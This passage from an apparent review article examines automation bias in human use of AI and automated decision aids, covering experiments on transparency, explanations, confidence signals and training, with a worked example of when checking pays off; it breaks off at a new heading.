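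Twelve of the 17 studies used people who were not experts in the job, typically students, and the smallest had ten participants. As an exception, Skraaning and Jamieson ran three experiments with licensed nuclear plant operators. When displays showed what automation was doing to individual components, partly beside the components, operators responded faster to problems and detected more of them. In the third experiment, operators who had separate displays describing the activities of an agent that ran the whole plant detected fewer problems and verified less information. Information beside a component probably makes it quicker to check, whereas a separate screen is one more thing to watch and may lead operators to assume that all is well. But the automation also differed between the experiments, so the location of the displays may not explain the different results.

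Other summaries disagree about how well transparency works. Chen, Barnes and colleagues, who developed the three-level model, reported that performance consistently improved across their own experiments as agents became more transparent. Rajabiyazdi's *Meta-analysis of Automation Transparency* combined ten studies and could not conclude that transparency improves task performance on average. Transparency may still have an effect, since its benefits may depend on the task.

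*Trust Exercises and Automation Transparency* (Bond, Glenister and colleagues, 2021) found that more transparency increased workload and overwhelmed participants, without changing performance. The 45 participants directed drones in a fishing game modelled on the work of a US Navy patrol aircraft. At the lowest level of transparency, a drone that could not drop its line reported only "Error". At the highest, it added that it was out of spotted bait. This extra detail explained why a drone had failed to do something, not why a recommendation was right or wrong, so the study is better evidence on overload than on automation bias.

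*Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, a 2024 experiment with 131 students, tested reliance more directly. On each of 200 missions, a decision aid recommended one of two uninhabited vehicles, and 25% of its recommendations were wrong. On half the missions, the students also saw graphs of how the aid had scored each vehicle and which conditions it had taken into account. If the aid had not accounted for rain on a vehicle's route, the rain symbol was missing from the graph.

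With the graphs, students accepted more of the right advice, decided faster and reported less workload. But they didn't reject more of the wrong advice, even though the mistake was on the screen. The graphs therefore improved decisions without reducing automation bias. One possible reason is that they made right advice easy to confirm but wrong advice hard to catch, because students had to compare the graph with the map to notice a missing symbol or a wrong number. In work by Bhaskara and colleagues, which the study cites, transparency made people worse at rejecting wrong advice.

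*Transparent systems, opaque results* also found a difference in that direction. An aid recommended manoeuvring left or right, and on eight trials it recommended the worse option. Participants followed it on 60.6% of those trials with transparency and 51.3% without. The difference was not statistically significant, and the data were too few to rule out either a modest benefit or a modest harm.

### Apartments, reviews and chest X-rays

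According to research cited in the Air Force paper, fewer than 1% of studies of explainable AI involve people using the models. Three of the better-known experiments with users are from 2021 and 2023.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Goldstein and colleagues (2021) ran a series of experiments in which 3,800 participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a statistical model. The model used either two or eight features of an apartment. Some participants saw the weight it gave each feature, while others saw only its prediction. All versions made essentially the same predictions, so any difference in participants' behaviour had to come from the display.

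People who saw the simple, visible model were better at predicting its prices. However, they did not follow it more closely when that would have helped them, and people who could see the weights were *worse* at correcting large mistakes. For example, the model priced an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms far too high. Participants only had to notice that the apartment was odd to doubt the price, but displaying the weights did not draw attention to this and gave them more numbers to read, which the researchers thought had caused overload. The display therefore satisfied the second premise of the argument for informing users, because people understood the model better, but not the fourth.

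Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, tested whether explanations help a person and an AI do better together than either does alone. More than 1,600 participants judged whether beer and book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law-school admission test. The AI was about as accurate as the people, so each could correct the other. Participants did better with the AI's help, but those who also saw explanations gained no more than those who saw only its answer and confidence. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer whether it was right or wrong.

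For the reviews, a typical explanation highlighted the words that had counted towards the AI's verdict. Participants could already read a whole review in a few seconds, so the highlighting saved little effort. It also drew attention to the evidence for the verdict. If a mostly negative review praises the label on the bottle, for example, highlighting that praise makes a wrong "positive" verdict look better supported.

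Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, asked 457 US hospital clinicians to read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judge how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes. Without AI, the clinicians were right 73.0% of the time. Predictions from a standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points, or by 4.4 points when they also saw an image explanation, which highlighted the regions of the chest X-ray that had influenced the model.

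The researchers also made deliberately biased models. One leaned towards diagnosing pneumonia whenever the patient was 80 or older, and its image explanation could highlight areas with no bearing on pneumonia, such as bone. Biased predictions cut the clinicians' accuracy by 11.3 percentage points without explanations and by 9.1 with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Here the explanation let clinicians find the evidence of the error in seconds. But to recognize the error, a clinician who saw highlighted bone also had to understand that the model might be using the patient's age as a shortcut. About two-thirds of the clinicians did not know that AI models could be biased in this way, and the explanation did not include that information.

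### Step-by-step reasoning and lists of diagnoses

LLMs can explain a diagnosis in ordinary medical language, which should be easier for a doctor to use than a highlighted image. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested this in an experiment with 101 US radiologists averaging 13.6 years of medical experience. Each diagnosed the same 20 real patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, giving 2,020 assessments. They typed in their diagnoses instead of choosing from a list.

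The researchers randomly assigned each radiologist to one of four groups. The control group worked without an LLM. The other three saw output from OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, with its mistakes left in. Each of these groups saw a different format: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood with a short justification for each, or a diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning.

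| Format | LLM's diagnosis right | Right diagnosis followed | Wrong diagnosis followed | Radiologists' accuracy compared with no LLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no explanation | 75% | 81.2–90.1% | 25.0–30.6% | +5.0 points (not significant) |
| List of five | 65% (first on the list) | 75.0–87.7% | 63.3–80.0% | +2.5 points (not significant) |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 90.8–94.0% | 30.4% | +12.2 points |

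The results are given as ranges because Spitzer and colleagues separated cases with correct explanations from those with incorrect ones. A radiologist "followed" the list if they gave the first diagnosis on it.

Step-by-step reasoning helped radiologists most. Those who saw it were 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis and 9.7 points more accurate than those who saw a list of possible diagnoses. Radiologists who saw the list followed a wrong first diagnosis at least twice as often as the other groups followed a wrong diagnosis. In three of the seven cases where the first diagnosis was wrong, the right one was further down the list.

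Length does not explain this, since the lists averaged 209 words and the step-by-step answers 189. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that five named options give doctors the illusion that the list is complete, so they stop thinking of others. Doctors also have five diagnoses to check instead of one. Although the list offered alternatives, it did not make a wrong favourite easier to detect.

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors spot the LLM's errors. Their figures support this only when step-by-step reasoning is compared with the list. Radiologists followed wrong diagnoses about as often with step-by-step reasoning (30.4%) as with little or no explanation (25.0–30.6%), but they followed right diagnoses more often. They also followed a right diagnosis slightly more often when the reasoning behind it was flawed (94.0%) than when it was sound (90.8%), which would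 be surprising if they were using the reasoning to decide. However, they may have recognised the diagnosis themselves, because the figures count any match with the LLM as following it, including cases the radiologist would have got right alone.

Part of the gain came from better advice. Asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%, so a radiologist who copied every answer would have gained five percentage points without reading the reasoning. Spitzer and colleagues adjusted for this statistically and still found an advantage for step-by-step reasoning. They found no significant effect when they looked only at cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong, though they point out that this excludes cases in which the LLM made a larger difference. When they adjusted for the radiologists' experience and skills, step-by-step reasoning was still clearly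 better than no LLM but not significantly better than the other two formats.

The experiment is good evidence against showing doctors a ranked list from a fallible model, and moderate evidence that step-by-step reasoning improves diagnosis. It does not show that the reasoning reduced automation bias. GPT-4 alone was also more accurate than any group of radiologists, so the radiologists lost more accuracy by rejecting its right answers than they gained by correcting its wrong ones.

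### More detail, same discrimination

*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), an experiment on AI advice based on several types of input, found a similar pattern. Some participants saw only the overall recommendation. Others also saw a separate recommendation for each type of input, an explanation in words, or both. Appropriate reliance was 61.8% with the overall recommendation alone and 66.9% with both additions.

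People improved only because they followed the AI more often. They became no better at telling right advice from wrong. Across all groups, participants overrode right advice in 20.8% of trials and wrong advice in 9.7%. These figures imply that the AI was right about three-quarters of the time, so a person who always followed it would have beaten the average in every group. Under these conditions, an explanation that only persuades people to follow the AI will raise the score, and a study that reports only the score will make people seem better at checking the advice.

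In *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (Daish, Dix and colleagues, 2026), 48 people without legal expertise decided whether to grant parole. The simulated AI's recommendations were right half the time, so following them gained nothing. In one condition, a chart showed how biased the AI supposedly was against an ethnic group. Participants agreed with the AI in 58.9% of cases without the chart and 56.6% with it, which was not a significant drop, and they found the system harder to use with the chart.

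The experimenters generated the charts at random and balanced them across recommendations, so a chart gave no clue about whether a particular recommendation was wrong. The charts could only have made people warier of the AI in general. The finding that they did not reduce agreement is therefore weak evidence about explanations that do point to errors.

### Experts and their own work

Results on explanations conflict partly because the users differ. Ziadeh and Knoche reviewed 37 studies and found that some reported automation bias and others little or none, even when the systems gave users a similar role. They say one of the field's main problems is too little testing with the intended users. In their account, experts rely less on local explanations because they can often decide from the raw data. A doctor, for example, may know the right treatment from the patient's results alone and would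 rather learn how the model works overall.

An experienced doctor can already check the system's answer with little effort, so a local explanation adds little. A beginner has more to gain, but may have no independent way to judge whether the explanation is sound. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, reviewed 35 studies and concluded that explanations often make a system more acceptable without improving decisions or reducing automation bias. They found that explanations that are too technical, too demanding or too simple may reinforce misplaced trust, especially among less experienced professionals who know little about AI.

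Explanations don't always help, even when users know the subject well. The clinicians in Jabbour's experiment were diagnosing the kind of patient they treat at work, but the explanations did little to protect them from the biased models.

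## Telling users how accurate and how certain the system is

A confidence signal is a number, colour or phrase showing how likely a particular output is to be correct. It can help a user catch a mistake even when the user can't see what is wrong, whereas an explanation helps only if the user can see the flaw in it. A doctor who sees "60% likely to be right" beside a risk score has a reason to examine the patient again, even without knowing what might be wrong with the score.

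### Accuracy, confidence and calibration

Overall accuracy is the share of a system's outputs that are correct. A model that is 90% accurate overall might be 99% likely to be right about one patient and 60% likely to be right about the next. The overall figure can help a user decide whether the system is worth using, but not which outputs to doubt.

Developers calculate confidence in several ways. For a random forest, a model made of many decision trees, they can average the probabilities that the trees give for an answer. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) lists three methods for LLMs. Developers can use the probability the model assigned to each word as it wrote, ask the model to rate its own answer, or ask the same question several times and see how closely the answers agree. None of these directly measures whether the answer is true.

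A system's stated confidence is calibrated if it matches how often the system is right, so that about 80% of the outputs marked "80%" are correct. Researchers can measure this by grouping outputs with similar confidence, finding the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group, and averaging the gaps. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), a study of people and AI answering questions together, cites earlier work showing that modern neural networks are poorly calibrated, with high-confidence predictions that are often wrong.

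To be useful, a confidence score has to be not only calibrated but also higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A system that is right 90% of the time and puts "90%" beside every answer is perfectly calibrated, but users learn only its overall accuracy.

### When a check is worth making

The earlier estimate of whether a check saves time works as a general rule. A user should check an output when

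*q*(1 − *p*)*L* > *c*

Here *p* is the chance that the output is right, *q* is the chance that a check catches an error, *L* is the loss from an accepted error and *c* is the cost of checking. The left side is the average loss that a check prevents.

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 outputs and 100 of them are wrong. A check catches 80% of errors (*q* = 0.8), an accepted error costs 100 and a check costs 5. A check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 5 ÷ (0.8 × 100), or 6.25%. A user who knows only that the AI is wrong 10% of the time should check everything.

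Now the designers add a light that turns red for 60 of the errors and for 90 correct outputs, and green for the rest.

| Light | Outputs | Errors | Chance of an error | Average loss a check prevents | Best action at a cost of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 150 | 60 | 40% | 32 | Check |
| Green | 850 | 40 | 4.7% | 3.8 | Accept |

The user should check the red outputs and accept the green ones, which means accepting 40 errors in the green outputs. The checks also miss 12 of the 60 errors in the red outputs, so the user accepts 52 errors in all.

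| Policy | Checks made | Errors accepted | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 0 | 100 | 10,000 |
| Check everything | 1,000 | 20 | 7,000 |
| Check red outputs only | 150 | 52 | 5,950 |

The traffic light cuts the number of accepted errors almost in half for someone who used to accept everything, but more than doubles it for someone who used to check everything. So a hospital whose staff already check carefully could end up with more errors after installing a good traffic light. The weighted total of errors and checks still falls for these users, because they make so many fewer checks. If an accepted error were weighted at more than about 133 instead of 100, the user should check the green outputs too.

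### One figure for the system or one for each case

*Beyond Predictions* (Behzad, Gurney and colleagues, 2025) compared these kinds of information in an experiment with 272 US adults. Participants saw details such as a person's age, education and working hours, and judged whether that person earned more than $80,000 a year. One group worked alone, while the other four saw a model's predictions, which were right in 32 of the 40 cases.

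One of these four groups saw only the model's predictions. A second also learned at the start that the model was 80% accurate. A third saw the model's confidence in each prediction, and the fourth saw the model's overall accuracy together with its accuracy for similar people. Everyone found out after each decision whether they had been right.

The table gives each group's average score and its odds of following the model compared with the group that saw only predictions. A figure of 2 means the odds doubled, and "n.s." marks differences that were not statistically significant.

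| Information | Average score | Odds of following right predictions | Odds of following wrong predictions with high confidence | Odds of following wrong predictions with low confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 78.0% | – | – | – |
| Prediction only | 79.0% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Plus overall accuracy | 79.6% | 1.3 | 1.3 (n.s.) | 1.4 (n.s.) |
| Plus confidence | 82.5% | 2.1 | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Plus accuracy for similar people | 81.5% | 2.2 | 1.9 | 0.6 |

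Telling people that the model was 80% accurate made them somewhat more likely to follow it, apparently whether it was right or wrong, and hardly changed their scores. The general warning in the earlier worked example had the reverse effect. Showing people the model's confidence in each prediction made them more selective about when to follow it, and they scored significantly better than people without AI. They also scored slightly better than the 80% the model would have scored alone.

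But neither of the case-by-case signals significantly reduced how often participants followed wrong predictions overall. Behzad and colleagues chose cases so that half of the model's errors came with misleadingly high confidence. Participants rejected more of the low-confidence errors but accepted more of the high-confidence ones, and these changes roughly cancelled out. Their scores improved because they followed more of the right predictions. A signal that showed low confidence for most errors would probably have reduced over-reliance as well.

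*Beyond Confidence Scores* (Gurney, Behzad and colleagues, 2026) applies the experiment to medicine and recommends showing doctors how well an AI did on similar past cases. It says this information was especially valuable when the AI was "wrong but confident", but the original figures don't support this very well. People who saw the accuracy for similar cases were more likely to follow these confident errors than people who saw only the predictions. They were less likely to follow them than people who saw the model's confidence, but that difference was not statistically significant.

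### Descriptions and disclaimers

Users often get a rough idea of a system's accuracy from how it is introduced, even without a number. Chu, Karcz and colleagues (2025), in *User Judgment of an AI Model is Biased by its Description*, tested this with a simulated system that gives feedback on practice job interviews. They described its AI as basic to some participants and advanced to others. Those told it was advanced agreed more with its outputs and were more willing to use them. The experiment varied how sophisticated the AI sounded, not any stated accuracy, so it shows that promotional language can increase reliance without informing users about errors.

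In *The Transparency Trap* (2026), participants rated passages of advice that came with different AI disclaimers. They generally found the advice credible whatever the disclaimer, and average trust across 378 ratings was 3.94 out of 5. These ratings measured how much participants said they trusted the advice, not whether they relied on it.

People can also fail to use good advice even when they are told how accurate it is. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026) told 27 people that an AI had been right about 76% of the time on visual puzzles. They got 37.0% right alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. If the AI did about as well on these puzzles as before, they would have scored far higher by copying it. No group worked without the accuracy figure, so the experiment can't show whether the figure had any effect.

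### Probabilities that people did not fully use

In a second experiment, Cohen and colleagues gave each participant ten hard puzzles, of which the AI got six right. Some participants saw the probability that the AI assigned to each possible answer. When the AI was wrong, these participants found the right answer 37.5% of the time, compared with 16.2% for those who saw an LLM's explanation. Each group had only 20 people, and the differences between groups narrowly missed statistical significance.

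People who saw the probabilities got 60.5% of the puzzles right, almost exactly what the AI would have scored alone. Cohen and colleagues calculated that the score would have risen to 69.5% under a simple policy of taking the AI's answer when its top two probabilities were far apart and otherwise keeping the person's answer. They worked this out afterwards from the same people's answers, so it may be somewhat optimistic, but it suggests that the probabilities contained useful information that the participants had missed.

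Showing participants the AI's probabilities did not help them answer logic questions from a law-school admission test. They got 47.0% right with the probabilities and 48.5% with the AI's answer alone. With an LLM's explanation they got 72.5%, well above the AI's own 60%, perhaps because they could follow the argument and look for a mistake in it. *AI, Take the Wheel* found that an AI's confidence did not strongly predict whether people switched their answers.

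The checking rule may partly explain these results, because a warning is useful only if the user can act on it. In the traffic-light example, a user who catches only 10% of errors prevents an average loss of 4 by checking a red output, which is less than the cost of the check. That user gains little from knowing that an answer is doubtful unless they can pass it to someone better at checking.

### Uncertainty in LLM answers

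A long answer from an LLM can contain a dozen claims, some much more certain than others. Villavicencio and colleagues tested whether showing uncertainty in more detail helps. They asked 192 US graduates who did not work in medicine to answer eight hard medical questions with the help of prepared LLM answers, half of which were wrong. Participants could open links in the answers or search the web.

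One group saw no uncertainty information, and another saw a single score for the whole answer. A third saw a diagram of the claims for and against the answer, with a score for each. The last group saw uncertain words highlighted in red.

| Uncertainty shown for | Right answers followed | Wrong answers followed | Participants' accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 82.7% | 51.7% | 65.7% |
| Whole answer | 76.6% | 55.1% | 61.7% |
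| Each reasoning step | 82.0% | 51.9% | 64.6% |
| Each word | 88.6% | 57.3% | 64.8% |

None of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Highlighting words made people agree with the LLM more often, by about the same amount for right and wrong answers. This may be because the highlighting shows how predictable a word was rather than how likely the claim is to be true. An LLM might give "begin" and "start" similar probabilities when it would state the same fact either way, or give a false drug name a high probability.

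People who saw the diagram searched the web less often than those with no uncertainty information (24.7% against 34.2%) and were less likely to click on links. They searched more when the LLM was wrong than when it was right, whereas the other group showed no such difference. Like the user with the traffic light, they checked less often but targeted their checks better. They still accepted as many wrong answers as the other group.

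Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the LLM's uncertainty scores may have been too optimistic to help. They wanted to test signals like those that current systems produce, so they did not select answers with good scores. The experiment is therefore stronger evidence against adding such scores to an LLM than against a well-calibrated signal.

Earlier research found that the wording of uncertainty also matters, with "I'm not sure, but..." reducing people's reliance on wrong answers more than "there is an uncertainty, but...". The length of an answer can also unintentionally signal confidence. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes experiments by Steyvers and colleagues in which 301 participants became more confident in an LLM's answers when the explanations were longer, but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

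### A traffic light for doctors

Professionals rarely take part in these experiments. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance on AI, found that 20 of 22 studies used lay people or crowd workers. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) is an exception. It reports a randomised trial with 72 doctors, all trained in using AI. AI training had not stopped flawed ChatGPT advice from misleading doctors in an earlier trial with 44 physicians, summarised in NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

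Each doctor assessed six written cases and could consult a recommendation from ChatGPT-5.1 on each one. The researchers had put clinically significant errors into three of the six recommendations. The control group saw only the recommendations, while the treatment group also saw two cues:

1. ChatGPT's accuracy on standard medical benchmarks.
2. A numerical rating and a traffic light for the particular recommendation.

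According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light is based on the confidence ratings that three LLMs (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1) give the recommendation. It is red if the average rating is below ChatGPT's benchmark accuracy, orange if the average is higher but below 100%, and green only if all three ratings are 100%. Even a green light comes with a standard safety warning.

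Reviewers who did not know which group a doctor was in scored the answers on the list of possible diagnoses, the findings for and against them, the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps. Doctors who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher on average (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9, *p* = 0.016). The cues probably helped, but the interval ranges from a very small benefit to almost twice the estimate.

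The trial cannot show which cue helped, because every doctor in the treatment group got both. To separate their effects, researchers would need two more groups, one with only the benchmark figure and one with only the traffic light. The experiment by Behzad and colleagues suggests that the light produced most of the benefit, since the overall accuracy figure barely changed scores there. However, the cues may work better together. Red means "below the benchmark figure", so a doctor who sees that figure may find the colour easier to interpret.

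It is also unclear how much of the gain came from less automation bias. The 7.6 points are an average over flawed and sound recommendations. If the whole gain came from the three flawed ones, the doctors improved by about 15 points on those cases, which would be strong evidence that they caught more errors. But they may have made better use of good advice, as the participants in the income experiment did. The planned comparison of results by signal colour could help tell these explanations apart, especially if the flawed recommendations mostly got red lights.

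Two features of the trial may make the cues look more useful than they would be in a clinic. Half of the recommendations were wrong, so a doctor who became more cautious about all of them lost relatively little. The researchers also planted the errors, and LLMs may spot planted errors more easily than those an LLM makes naturally. If ChatGPT misdiagnoses a patient because of a gap in the medical literature, the other two models may have learned from the same literature and rate the wrong diagnosis highly.

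### When the signal is wrong

The main objection to confidence signals is that users can over-rely on them too. A traffic-light signal is itself a decision aid because it in effect recommends accepting some outputs and checking others. In the income experiment, people were much more likely to follow a wrong prediction when the model was confident in it, so the signal made those errors harder to catch.

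Overconfidence is a serious problem for LLMs in particular. *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025) argues that LLMs are trained to produce likely text more than accurate text, which encourages overconfidence. In the paper's survey of 70 clinicians, 91.8% had encountered false medical information from an AI. A confidence signal based on the same model may give these errors a high score.

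Even a good signal can become misleading when conditions change. Suppose the hospital in the traffic-light example starts treating a different group of patients, and 10% of green outputs are now wrong. Checking a green output would now prevent an average loss of 8, which is enough to justify the check. But a doctor who still trusts the light accepts all 850 green outputs and lets 85 errors through instead of 40.

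The *p* in the checking rule should reflect everything the doctor knows. If a patient looks very ill, *p* can be much lower than the number on the screen, even when the light is green.

However, displaying an AI's confidence can also change how confident people are in their own judgement. *As Confidence Aligns* (2025) found that people's confidence in themselves moved towards the confidence that an AI displayed. This helps overconfident people when the AI is less confident than they are. But if the AI is even more confident, they become more overconfident and less likely to notice that they and the AI could both be wrong.

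Exaggerating an AI's confidence would be a poor way to reduce automation bias, because it would hide the cases where the AI is uncertain. It can still improve decisions when the AI is better than its users and they follow it too rarely, as in the puzzle experiment. *Does Calibration Affect Human Actions?* (2025) reviews a study in which people made more accurate decisions when an AI appeared more confident than it was.

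A better response is to keep measuring whether the signal is right by checking some green outputs as well as red ones. Staff who check only red outputs would never notice a rise in errors among the green ones. In a random sample of 200 green outputs, a hospital would expect to find about nine errors if the signal were still as accurate as it was at first, and 20 if the error rate had risen to 10%.

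## What training changes and what it leaves unchanged

Better displays, explanations and confidence signals require redesigning the system. Training changes the user instead, so a hospital can offer it even for software it cannot modify. But "training" can mean a short warning, a 20-hour course or regular practice in a simulator, and these work in different ways.

| Training | What learners do | What it should change |
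|---|---|---|
| Instruction about automation bias | Hear that people over-rely on machines and how to avoid it | The belief that one is not at risk, and the habit of acting without checking |
| AI literacy training | Study how AI systems work, where they fail and how to check them | False beliefs about what the system can do |
| Failure exposure | Use the system and meet its actual errors | The expectation that it will work every time, and the habit of not checking |

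AI literacy training and failure exposure can use the same examples. If a lecturer shows a wrong diagnosis on a slide and explains the error, the students learn a fact about the system. In failure exposure, they encounter the wrong diagnosis while using the system, have to decide what to do about it, and may believe it.

The students in Skitka's first experiment knew that their aid made mistakes, yet they followed most of its wrong instructions. That result suggests that over-reliance comes mostly from inattention and habit. If so, a course that only corrects beliefs should reduce it less than practice that makes people check.

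### Telling people about the bias

In a second experiment for NASA, Skitka tried to reduce these errors. All 144 students flew the same kind of simulated flight with the automated aid, which again failed to announce six events and gave six wrong instructions.

One group was told that they could check the aid against the gauges and map, and another that they must. The remaining students were told that they must check it and were also taught about automation bias: that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid those errors.

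| What students heard | Wrong instructions followed (of 6) |
|---|---|
| They could check the aid | 3.84 |
| They must check the aid | 3.31 |
| They must check the aid, plus an explanation of automation bias | 2.59 |

Explaining the bias to students cut commission errors by about a third compared with the usual instructions. The order to check had no significant effect by itself, so the explanation seems to account for most of the reduction. Students who heard it still followed 43% of the wrong instructions in the same session. The experiment can't show how much of the benefit would last through a month of routine flights.

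None of the instructions given to students reduced omission errors, which averaged 1.85 out of six. This is probably because a wrong prompt from the automated aid appears on the screen and can remind the student of the lesson, while nothing appears when the aid misses an event. To catch those events, the student has to keep checking the gauges throughout the flight while also steering.

Half of the students saw the word "Verify" with every instruction from the aid, which made no difference. The word appeared whether the aid was right or wrong, so it did not indicate which instructions to doubt.

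Skitka also tested whether a second person helps, in a study later published as *Automation bias and errors* (2000). Forty-eight students flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. In each pair, one student steered and pressed the buttons. The other helped monitor the flight while doing two-digit multiplications, which stood in for a co-pilot's other duties. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the students who flew alone.

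One possible explanation is social loafing, the tendency to make less effort when others share the task. Skitka cites an experiment in which people watched a screen for brief flashes, and those in groups of three made more than twice as many errors as those working alone. The arithmetic may also have kept the co-pilots too busy to help. A companion simulation at NASA's Ames Research Center found automation bias in two-person crews of real pilots, but it didn't test pilots flying alone, so it can't show what the second pilot contributed.

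Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, concludes that automation bias "cannot be prevented by training or instructions". That is consistent with Skitka's results if "prevented" means eliminated. But a one-third reduction in commission errors makes a short briefing worthwhile, and Manzey's own laboratory has found larger reductions from exposing people to automation failures.

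### Letting people meet the system's errors

Dietrich Manzey's group at the Berlin Institute of Technology tested failure exposure with a simulated spacecraft. Participants supervised a life-support system that kept oxygen, pressure and other conditions within limits. When something broke, a decision aid sounded an alarm, named the fault and suggested a repair. They also had to record a reading every minute and click on a symbol whenever it appeared.

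Participants check the aid's diagnosis by clicking to open tank levels, flow rates and graphs, and each reading disappears after ten seconds. The click log therefore records what each person checked before accepting a diagnosis.

Bahner, Hüper and Manzey used this simulation in a 2008 experiment with 24 people. During training, some participants only heard that the aid could fail, while others also saw it make wrong diagnoses. This second group later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but the training did not eliminate complacency.

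Near the end of the experiment, the aid gave every participant a wrong diagnosis. *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012) reports that 21% of them, about five people, followed it. These people had generally not been checking the aid properly before. The experiment is good evidence that seeing an aid fail makes people check it more, but five errors are too few to show how many errors this prevents.

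Manzey and colleagues later ran a larger experiment with 88 engineering students. Half of them saw the aid give a wrong diagnosis at the start of the session, after training had ended, so they experienced the failure on the job. The aid then gave either five or 20 correct diagnoses before it gave a wrong one.

| Correct diagnoses before the final wrong one | Followed it, with no earlier failure | Followed it, after an earlier failure |
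|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 of 22 | 0 of 22 |
| 20 | 3 of 22 | 2 of 22 |
| Total | 9 of 44 (20.5%) | 2 of 44 (4.5%) |

Overall, a single earlier failure cut commission errors by more than three-quarters, a statistically significant difference. In the longer sessions, students who had experienced the failure opened 97.4% of the readings they needed to verify the aid's diagnoses, compared with 92.0% for the others. They did not take significantly longer.

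Unlike a general warning, this extra checking is selective. A student who checks a right diagnosis will usually find that the readings confirm it, and can then accept it. Checking takes effort, but the student doesn't have to reject good advice.

The students' trust in the aid fell sharply after the early failure and recovered slowly as the aid got diagnoses right, but their level of checking stayed high. Manzey and colleagues think this suggests that a failure affects behaviour for longer than it affects trust. The evidence that an early failure reduces errors is weaker. Almost all of the benefit came in the short sessions, where six students followed the wrong diagnosis without an earlier failure and none did after one. After 20 correct diagnoses, three students without an earlier failure followed the wrong diagnosis, compared with two who had seen one. With such small numbers, the protection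 may have faded or the difference may be due to chance. Even the longest sessions lasted only about two hours, whereas an operator might go months between failures.

### Checking without taking anything in

More checking does not always catch the error. Of the 11 students who followed the final wrong diagnosis, six had not opened all the readings they needed. The other five had opened all of them, and the readings contradicted the aid's diagnosis.

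The experimenters stopped the simulation at that point and asked the students what they had seen. Four of the five could not report it correctly. Three of these said the nitrogen flow was normal, as it would have been if the aid were right, but it was much lower. The fifth student knew about all the contrary evidence but followed the aid anyway, and could not explain why.

Manzey and colleagues call this "looking-but-not-seeing". It was even more common in the same paper's first experiment, where 11 of the 18 participants who followed a wrong diagnosis had opened all the necessary readings. The 747 pilots who looked at the mode label and did nothing about it behaved similarly.

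This is a problem for an employer who trains people to check and then monitors whether they do, because a record that a doctor opened the scan before approving the AI's diagnosis does not prove that the doctor compared the two. The result also makes it harder to choose between Skitka's two explanations of commission errors, that people never look or that they discount what they see. Most of these five students had looked but had nothing in mind to discount.

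### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

Practice with missed alarms may not prepare people for wrong diagnoses. Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* with 24 engineering students, excluding one who didn't follow the procedure. They warned all the students that the aid might fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also failed to detect two of the ten faults during training.

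The students then worked for 100 minutes. The aid handled the first nine faults correctly, missed the 10th and 13th, and gave a wrong diagnosis for the 14th.

| | Only heard that the aid might fail | Also met missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Missed the first unannounced fault | 80% | 18.2% |
| Missed the second unannounced fault | 22.2% | 18.2% |
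| Relevant readings opened to verify a diagnosis | About 60% | About 60% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | About 74% | About 74% |

The last two rows give averages for all the students, because the groups did not differ on these measures.

Exposing students to failures during training greatly reduced omission errors, which Skitka's instructions had not reduced. The difference between these students and the others disappeared by the second unannounced fault, presumably because the others had learned the same lesson from the first. The main advantage of the training was that its students learned this during practice, before a missed fault could do damage.

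However, practice with missed alarms did not help people deal with wrong diagnoses. Bahner and colleagues report that in an earlier experiment, practice with wrong diagnoses made people check diagnoses more carefully but did not make them monitor the system more closely when there was no alarm. They regard this as sensible, since a fault in one function is not necessarily a reason to distrust another. They recommend that training include failures of every function.

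That is practical for an aid with two functions but much harder for an LLM, which can summarise a record, suggest a diagnosis and calculate a dose, and can get each task wrong in many ways. If the Berlin results carry over, a doctor who has caught an LLM inventing a reference may still accept a wrong dose from it.

In this experiment, 74% of students followed a wrong diagnosis, compared with about 21% in the one by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, although both used much the same task. Because the gap is so large, neither figure is a good guide to how common automation bias is in the workplace. The comparisons between groups within each experiment are more informative, but they come from small numbers of participants over a few hours.

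### Doctors who had taken an AI course

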